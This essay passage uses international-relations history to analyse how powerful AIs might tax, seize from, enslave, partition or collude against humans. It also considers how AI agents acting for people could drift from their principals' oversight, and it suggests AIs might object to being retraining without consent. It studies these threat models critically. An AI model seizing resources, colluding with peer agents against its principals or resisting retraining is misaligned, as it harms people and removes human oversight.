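Even when its subjects have no rival to run to, a sole ruler has a stake in what they produce, an idea Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson. People who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so the AI's later gains fall to s as before. The same inequality applies, and a patient AI taxes people instead of ruining them.

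In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Humans can still refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance. Let E be what the AI gains from buying zinc and I what it gains from ignoring people and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI values it at only β times E, and it pays if

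βE ≥ I

If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this case from a study of traders and bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

In the table, a human loses h a year to an AI that takes only part, f to the rival after fleeing, and H when an AI takes everything. The smallest loss is h and the largest is H.

| What restrains the AI | If the AI holds back | If it does not |
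|---|---|---|
| Humans can flee | Humans lose h every year | They lose H in the first year and f in each later year |
| The AI has a stake in their output | Humans lose h every year | They lose H every year |
| Humans can withhold output | Humans get the full gains from trade | They live at subsistence level and the AI ignores them |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse with each case. That fits the first two cases, at least when the AI is impatient. It doesn't fit the third, because humans who successfully withhold their output get the same payoff as from trading under a strong government, and do better than those who pay tax to a patient ruler.

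This good result optimistically assumes that the AI will keep to the trade. Once the zinc exists, an AI that can take whatever it likes could take more than it paid for, and perhaps take back the payment too. Humans would be safer if they were paid in something they could use up at once, such as food or medical treatment.

Thompson expects AIs to be patient because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects to live for ever may still want resources soon if it can use them to gain more. If an AI can double its resources every year, a tonne of zinc next year is worth only half a tonne now, so its δ is 0.5. That would leave the AI in the example exactly indifferent between taxing people and ruining them. An AI in a race with a rival would be even less patient.

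### Whether rivals would take refugees

Being able to leave an AI protects people only if another AI will take them in. That AI must value what they produce more than its good relations with the AI they left. Thompson accepts that AIs might collude, and in that case treats humans as subjects of a monopolist.

In seventeenth-century Russia, great landowners who were short of labour often took in peasants who had run away from smaller estates. The smaller landlords petitioned the tsar for years, and the law code of 1649 abolished the time limit for recovering runaways. This strengthened the landlords' rules for respecting one another's claims and left the peasants worse off. AIs could similarly agree to return people who fled from one to another. The closer the AIs came to being a society, the easier such an agreement would be to keep, so people might have a better chance of escape if the AIs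 were only a system.

People who leave also cannot take land with them. In Thompson's model, they move part of their capacity to produce zinc, but an actual refugee would bring mostly skills and leave the mine behind. If the AI wanted the mine and could run it with robots, it might prefer that the people leave.

### Whether human work would be worth buying

Both arguments depend on human output being worth something to AIs that are better than people at every job. For this, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up least. In their example, Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice does better to hire Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

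An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. Even if it could maintain its computers better than people could, it might pay people to do it so that it could use all its computing power to look for primes. There are infinitely many primes, so looking for them would always be a better use of that power than maintenance.

Alice, however, hires Betty because there is only one Alice. If she could copy herself for $50, Betty would lose the job. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs can copy themselves and so will not be short of time, but suggest that they will be short of chips or energy instead. If chips are scarce, AIs may hire people, since people do not need chips to live. If energy is scarce, AIs will not want to spend any on keeping people alive, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI would then seize the world's power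 supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Even if chips are the scarce resource, the wage may be too low to live on. Suppose an AI could do an hour of a technician's work with computing time worth 50 cents to it. Comparative advantage would still hold, because the AI would gain by hiring a person for 40 cents. But it would never pay the $2 an hour that the person needed for food and shelter. Salib and Goldstein think wages could be very high, because the more an AI can achieve with its chips, the more it will pay to avoid wasting them. That is plausible while chips are scarce. But if AIs could build chip factories cheaply, the value of an extra hour of computing would fall towards the cost of producing it, and wages would fall too.

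American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but by 1960 their work was rarely worth the pasture they needed. Unlike horses, people own property and could live on the income from it. But then they would depend on AIs respecting their property, and their labour would no longer give AIs a reason to do so.

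Comparative advantage also does not show that trade is better for the AI than seizure. If a person's work is worth $1,000 a year to an AI, but the land and energy that support the person are worth $3,000 a year, the AI gains $2,000 a year by taking the land and energy and losing the work. Thompson's inequality has the same problem. Suppose people own property worth 100 to the AI, and the AI could tax them only 1 a year and would get nothing more from them after taking everything. The AI would then refrain from seizure only if δ were at least 0.99.

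Humans with nothing to sell might still be able to protect themselves by threatening something AIs need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. Like any means of retaliation, the system would have to survive a first strike, and it would not give AIs a reason to trade with humans.

### Trading partners who are not members

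People could be well worth trading with and still have no claim under the rules that AIs kept among themselves. Herodotus describes how Carthaginian merchants traded with a people on the Atlantic coast of Africa. The merchants laid out their goods on the beach, went back to their ships and raised a smoke signal. The local people then left gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and sailed away. Otherwise they waited on board for more. Historians doubt some of the details, but the arrangement could work without a shared language or a court. Each side had reason to deal honestly so that the other would come back, and that is enough for a convention.

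Under the arrangement that Salib and Goldstein propose, a person whom an AI had cheated could sue it. Members of a society have that remedy, but humans would keep it only while courts could make the AI pay. If courts lost that power, AIs might still buy from people because they wanted the next delivery. A seller who received half the agreed price could refuse to sell again, but could no longer force the AI to pay the other half. Humans would then have lost their membership, even though the trade would look much the same from outside.

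The peaceful outcomes Thompson describes would not make humans members either. Thompson counts slavery as one way a ruler can have a stake in what people produce, and expects a patient AI to provide "healthcare, sustenance, and education to its human assets" if they produce more as a result. If another AI injured one of these people, the owner might well demand compensation, but it would be for the owner's own loss, as in Hart's example of the slave owners.

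An AI might come closer to admitting people as members if it limited its own power. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes done this to encourage investment, and that an AI could adopt a fixed tax schedule or promise a fair hearing before it took anything. Anyone it overtaxed could then appeal to a rule. But nobody else could make the AI follow the rule, and it would have reason to do so only for people whose output it wanted. A miner too old to work could still complain about an unlawful tax, but the AI would lose nothing by ignoring the complaint unless younger miners noticed and dug less.

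## What standing an outsider can have

The people who traded with the Carthaginian merchants had reason to expect honesty but nobody to complain to if they were cheated. Many other outsiders have had more protection. Some had armies that the members of a society feared, some had treaties with those members, and some could sue a member in the member's own courts. Humans outside a society of AIs could therefore be in very different positions, and membership would not guarantee their safety.

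### A neighbour the members fear

Persia was outside the society of the classical Greek cities but part of their system. In Bull's account, the cities always planned with Persia in mind, either as a threat to unite against or as a power that might intervene in their quarrels. The Greeks regarded the Persians as barbarians. Persia had no share in the common games or the oracle at Delphi, and it was not covered by the rules with which the cities tried to limit their wars with one another.

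Persia did well for a long time without those rules. It paid for the fleet that Sparta used to win its long war against Athens, and in 386 BC its king dictated a peace that gave him the Greek cities of Asia Minor. He could do this because he had money and soldiers that the Greeks could not take from him, and because they distrusted one another enough to accept his help.

To be a feared neighbour of AIs, humans would need forces that AIs could not disable and something that rival AIs wanted, such as power stations or chip factories. Humans would also have to understand the disputes among the AIs. Persian governors learned much from Greek exiles, and humans would probably have to rely on AI informants in the same way.

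Fear of an outsider can also unite the members. In 334 BC Alexander led Macedonian and Greek troops into Persia, presenting the war as revenge for Persia's invasion of Greece almost 150 years earlier. Persia's power had protected it while the Greeks were divided, but gave them a common cause once a single ruler controlled most of them. If humans could still do serious damage to AIs, that threat might unite the AIs in the same way.

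### Treaties without common rules

The Ottoman Empire belonged to the European system of states from the sixteenth century. According to Bull, for about three hundred years both sides denied having any common interests or values and held that their agreements with each other were not binding. They still made agreements. France and the Ottomans shared an enemy in the Habsburgs, and each could see what it would lose if the other withdrew.

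Tanodomdej (2024), in *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, cites a 1535 treaty between Sultan Suleiman and Francis I of France. Treaties of this kind let foreigners live under their own law in the host's country, and the host could revoke the privilege at any time. By the nineteenth century, Europeans in the Ottoman Empire still had similar privileges, but the sultan was weaker and could no longer revoke them.

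Something similar could happen to any special legal status that humans gave AI systems. An AI company's right to settle disputes before its own arbitrators would be a concession for as long as a legislature could withdraw it. If the legislature lost that power, the same right would put AIs beyond the reach of human law.

The *Treaty of Paris* of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, declared the Ottoman Empire "admitted to participate in the advantages of the Public Law and System" of Europe. Six European rulers promised to respect its independence and territory. The sultan in turn promised to improve the status of his Christian subjects, according to Infoplease's *Paris, Congress of*. The Ottomans had an army and a government to bargain with, and had just fought beside Britain and France against Russia. Some scholars think European states had in practice treated the empire as a party to their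 public law for decades, so the declaration may have changed less than it seems.

Admission did not make the empire an equal. As *A Victorian Embarrassment* explains, it implied full sovereign rights, but Europeans in Ottoman lands kept their own consular courts. Austria-Hungary and Britain had both promised in 1856 to respect the empire's territory, but in 1878 Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia and Britain took over the administration of Cyprus. Bull thought full equality perhaps came only with the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923. By then the empire had gone, and the Turkish government that signed it had won a war to avoid a much worse treaty.

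To hold the position the Ottomans held in the sixteenth century, humans would have to be strong enough to be worth having as an ally, and at least one AI would have to fear a rival more than it feared them. Humans would not have to share any values with AIs or even trust them, but the position would be hard to keep.

### Judged by the members' own standard

China, Japan and Siam had to deal with a European society of states that said it would accept them once they were civilised. In a 1984 book, the political scientist Gerrit Gong reconstructed what this "standard of civilisation" required. A state had to protect life, liberty and property, especially those of foreigners. It needed a reasonably efficient bureaucracy, permanent diplomatic channels and effective courts, and had to obey international law. It also had to give up customs that Europeans found unacceptable, such as polygamy and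 slavery.

Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, argues that no such clear standard ever existed. The lawyer Thomas Lawrence wrote in the 1890s that nobody could lay down a general rule, and later that the powers concerned had to judge each case on its merits. Other lawyers disagreed even about how a state was supposed to join. *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* notes that nobody ever codified the criteria, and that the standard served to justify colonialism as well as to control entry. Lai quotes enough lawyers to be convincing, but Gong's list is probably still a fair guide to what Europeans complained about.

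States that had not yet satisfied the Europeans were bound by unequal treaties. In the Bowring Treaty of 1855, Siam gave Britain's consular courts a role in disputes between British and Siamese subjects and accepted limits on its own tariffs. The United States and other powers then obtained similar terms, among them Japan, which had itself been bound by such treaties. A newcomer to a society may well copy how its members treat outsiders. So if AIs admitted a few people, perhaps those with the closest links to AI systems, other people could not assume that those admitted would speak up for them.

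Under an arrangement like Siam's, a woman in Lyon whose savings an AI had stolen would have to take her case to a tribunal of AIs, which would apply rules that AIs had written. The AI could ignore the French courts. She would have more standing than the researcher whom one agent's veto protected in July 2026, because she could complain in her own name and might win. But Tanodomdej mentions the injustices that Siamese subjects suffered in consular courts, and the woman could expect some of the same.

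Japan escaped from this position faster than the others. Between 1871 and 1873, a mission of its leading politicians toured the West to ask for better treaties and failed. Bismarck told them that great powers used the law of nations when it suited them and force when it did not. Japan then adopted a constitution and legal codes on European lines and built up its army and navy. In July 1894, about two weeks before declaring war on China, it persuaded Britain to give up its consular courts in Japan within five years.

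Japan also used the war to display its legal knowledge. Lai describes how legal advisers to the Japanese army and navy wrote books in French and English to show Europeans that Japan had obeyed the laws of war and China had not. At Port Arthur, however, Japanese troops killed civilians for days. The Oxford professor Thomas Holland described this massacre of women and children in detail, but concluded that Japan's conduct was otherwise worthy of the most civilised nations of Europe. In his view, even before the war "Japan was admitted on probation, while China was only a candidate for admission". The consular courts in Japan closed in 1899.

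Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, concludes that obeying the rules was enough for ordinary membership, while a high rank took skill in using them, including explaining breaches away. Lai makes a similar point about China, where hardly anyone could argue the country's case to Europeans in their own legal terms. But Britain signed its new treaty before the war began, and Miyazaki notes that other accounts of Japan's rise stress Britain's worries about Russian expansion. Japan also won the war, so it is hard to tell how much its lawyers contributed to its rise.

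Siam is a useful comparison because it reformed its laws without defeating anyone. Tanodomdej dates the end of extraterritoriality there to 1939, forty years after it ended in Japan. In China it lasted until 1943, when Britain and the United States needed the country as an ally. So reform could work for a weaker state, but slowly, and being needed by a powerful ally seems to have worked better. Even Japan's success had limits. Germany, Russia and France made it give back some of the territory it had won from China, and in 1919 the Paris Peace Conference did not adopt Japan's proposal on racial equality.

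AIs could have a standard of their own, and parts of it might resemble Gong's list. They might ask whether humans protected AI property, had a government that could enforce an agreement, and kept open a channel of communication that AIs could use. They might also object to certain human customs, such as retraining a mind without its consent, which could shock them much as widow-burning shocked the Victorians. Humans could meet most of these demands by changing their laws, as Japan did, but they could not meet a demand to answer within a thousandth of a second or to open their minds to inspection.

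A vague standard would let AIs raise a new objection whenever humans answered the old ones. Lai thinks vagueness also helped Japan, which could decide for itself what "civilisation" meant and then present the results. Humans might try the same with "trustworthy" or "fair", especially since AIs learned those words from human writing. But Japan's lawyers were trying to persuade people about as able as themselves, who had studied the same textbooks.

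An outsider also keeps whatever internal order it has. According to an article on the international relations website E-IR, Bull thought it absurd to suppose that ancient states such as China and Persia became sovereign only when they joined the European society. Humans who failed an AI standard would still have parliaments, courts and contracts among themselves. The value of these institutions would depend on how much of people's lives AIs had come to decide.

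### Wards and protectorates

The German lawyer Georg Jellinek held that the foreign armies marching on Beijing in 1900 were fighting outside international law. They should still behave humanely, he wrote, "not because China can demand it as a right" but so that civilised nations did not disgrace themselves. Hume's "gentle usage" of the weak also depended on the character of the strong. A protectorate is an attempt to turn such restraint into a duty. The protected state usually keeps its ruler and many of its laws, while the protector defends it and conducts its foreign affairs.

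A ward can hardly complain about its guardian. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and took over its diplomacy. Two years later the Korean emperor secretly sent three envoys to the peace conference at The Hague to protest. The conference would not admit them, because Japan now spoke for Korea. Japan then forced the emperor to abdicate, and in 1910 it annexed the country. The Tasmanians who moved to an island under a promise of government care had even less chance of being heard.

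The League of Nations tried to improve on this after the First World War. It put former German and Ottoman territories under mandates, with a commission to supervise the governing powers. The inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. Iraq came out of British mandate in 1932 and joined the League, so at least one ward became a member this way, though Britain kept its air bases there.

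For humans to be wards on decent terms, some AI would have to want to be their guardian, and other AIs would have to care enough to check how well it was doing. Humans would also need a way to reach those other AIs without going through the guardian, and some prospect of release from guardianship.

Most colonies became independent within about thirty years of 1945. According to another E-IR article, most people in the first half of the twentieth century had thought colonies would need many decades, if not centuries, before they could be independent members of international society. The existing members largely gave up their old standard for admission, which not all the colonies had met, once they accepted that peoples had a right to govern themselves and once colonies had become expensive to hold. If humans became wards of AIs, they might therefore have a better chance of release through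 a change in what the AIs believed than through catching up with them. The colonies had some influence over the members' change of view because many of them organised strikes, boycotts or armed revolts, but humans would have no such influence if they had surrendered every means of making trouble.

### When a society lets its members disappear

Membership in the society of states did not protect Poland from partition. Bull observes that the number of states in Europe fell steadily between 1648 and 1815, as larger powers divided or absorbed small ones. The society of states allowed this, and even justified it by the balance of power. If one great power gained territory, the others expected compensation, which was often easiest to take from a weak member.

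In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans, and its gains alarmed Austria. Prussia proposed that all three powers take land from Poland instead. Poland lost almost a third of its territory in 1772, and two more partitions had taken the rest by 1795. The Ottoman Empire, which did not belong to the European society, lost much less in its war with Russia.

The same thing could happen to humans as small members of a society of AIs. Suppose three AIs each control 100 units of computing power, and one of them builds another 20. The other two might fight it, or they might each demand 20 units of human-owned computing power to restore the balance. All three would probably prefer taking from humans to fighting. They could do this while still regarding humans as members with rights, as long as they thought peace among themselves was more important.

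Bull's explanation is that the great powers regarded themselves as the guardians of the society and put its survival ahead of the independence of any one member. A society can have different priorities. Since 1945 states have rarely disappeared through conquest, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 a large coalition drove it out. Kuwait's oil must have helped, but many states that didn't need it also condemned the annexation because they were small themselves and feared the same fate. Humans would want to join a society of AIs that had many weak members with that fear.

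Siam stayed outside the European society of states for most of the nineteenth century and kept its independence. If humans had to choose between Poland's position in 1770 and Siam's in 1870, Siam's would be much better, despite its humiliations.

### Humans as principals

All of this treats humans and AIs as separate parties. If AIs instead dealt with one another only on behalf of people, firms and governments, those principals would be the members, just as the members of the society of states are countries and not the ambassadors who speak for them. Holds, mailboxes and signed messages would then be something like the customs of a diplomatic corps.

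In *Into the mist*, a 2026 essay prompted by Moltbook, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, expects large parts of the internet to fill with agents whose conversations people cannot follow. He expects people to send AI "emissaries" to interpret and act for them, but worries that the emissaries may be swayed by other agents, "their true peers".

Diplomats have always been tempted to change sides, and governments move them every few years partly to limit this. But even if an envoy stays loyal, the link to the principal may break when the principal no longer understands what the envoy is agreeing to. A person who receives a one-page summary of ten thousand negotiations can approve it, but has hardly decided anything.

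The link can also break when the envoy becomes too strong to dismiss. For most of the seven centuries before 1868, shoguns ruled Japan in the name of an emperor who had little say. In 1858 the shogun's government signed a commercial treaty with the United States although the emperor had refused to approve it. He was still formally the principal, and his title helped the shogun's opponents when they overthrew the government in his name ten years later. But without their armies, his objection would have changed nothing.

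Sometimes an agent keeps working after its principal has gone or lost contact with it. Lithuania's legation in Washington stayed open for the fifty years after the Soviet Union annexed the country in 1940, because the United States never recognised the annexation. Its diplomats remained loyal to a state that could not send them instructions. An AI might similarly go on managing a family's investments after the family had died out or lost the password, and though its conduct might be admirable, nobody could correct it.

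In July 2026 the channel was missing from the start. The agent thought it had "No user" to tell about the attack, though OpenAI was responsible for it and would certainly have wanted to know. It didn't think of anyone as being there, so it wasn't rejecting its principal's authority.

States handle some of these problems through credentials. A new ambassador presents a letter from the head of state, and if that state recalls the ambassador, the host stops dealing with them. Under a similar practice among AIs, each agent would have to show whom it acted for, and other agents would refuse to deal with it once that person had dismissed it. The signatures of July 2026 did not show whom an agent acted for. People would then have a claim that other agents upheld, which is more than an owner's power to switch off a computer. The practice would be hardest to maintain for agents that had their own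 money and computers, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property might secure peace but weaken agents' representation of people.

Even if agents represented people faithfully, they would not represent everyone equally. A bank could afford a better agent than most of its customers could, and someone with no agent might have no voice at all, much as stateless people have long had no state to speak for them.

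### Order among states and order among people

Bull distinguished international order, which sustains the goals of the society of states, from world order, which sustains the basic goals of social life among humankind as a whole. He thought world order was more fundamental because its ultimate units are individual human beings, who remain when states and empires break up. He also thought it came first morally, because any value that order among states has comes from helping to bring order to people's lives.

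An arrangement can serve order among states while harming people. Dividing Poland helped to keep three great powers from fighting one another, so it arguably served international order in the short run. But because states are supposed to exist for people, the Poles and their sympathisers could say that the arrangement had failed by its own standards.

People could say the same of a society of AIs acting for human principals if its members cooperated smoothly while the principals lost their homes. A society of AIs with no principals could still meet all five of Bull's tests. Its members might be secure, keep their agreements and respect one another's possessions. But human beings would not be its ultimate units, so a famine among people would not be a failure of that society, just as a famine among foxes is not a failure of ours.

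One could reply that the AIs would be the ultimate units. If their lives can go well or badly, order among them might be worth having for their sake, and Bull's argument would extend to them. But it is hard to say what the units would be. Bull relied on individuals being more lasting than the groups they form, whereas an instance may run for an hour and leave behind a model, a file of memories and a thousand copies. Even if that were settled, including AIs among the beings who count would give no reason to exclude humans.

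World order also requires some way for individuals to be heard. Traditionally, a person wronged by a foreign government had to hope that her own government would take up the claim, and it could refuse. Since 1998, someone with a complaint against a member state of the Council of Europe has been able to go directly to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. People represented by AIs would need a similar way to complain about their own agents, because an agent that had betrayed its principal could not be relied on to report the betrayal.
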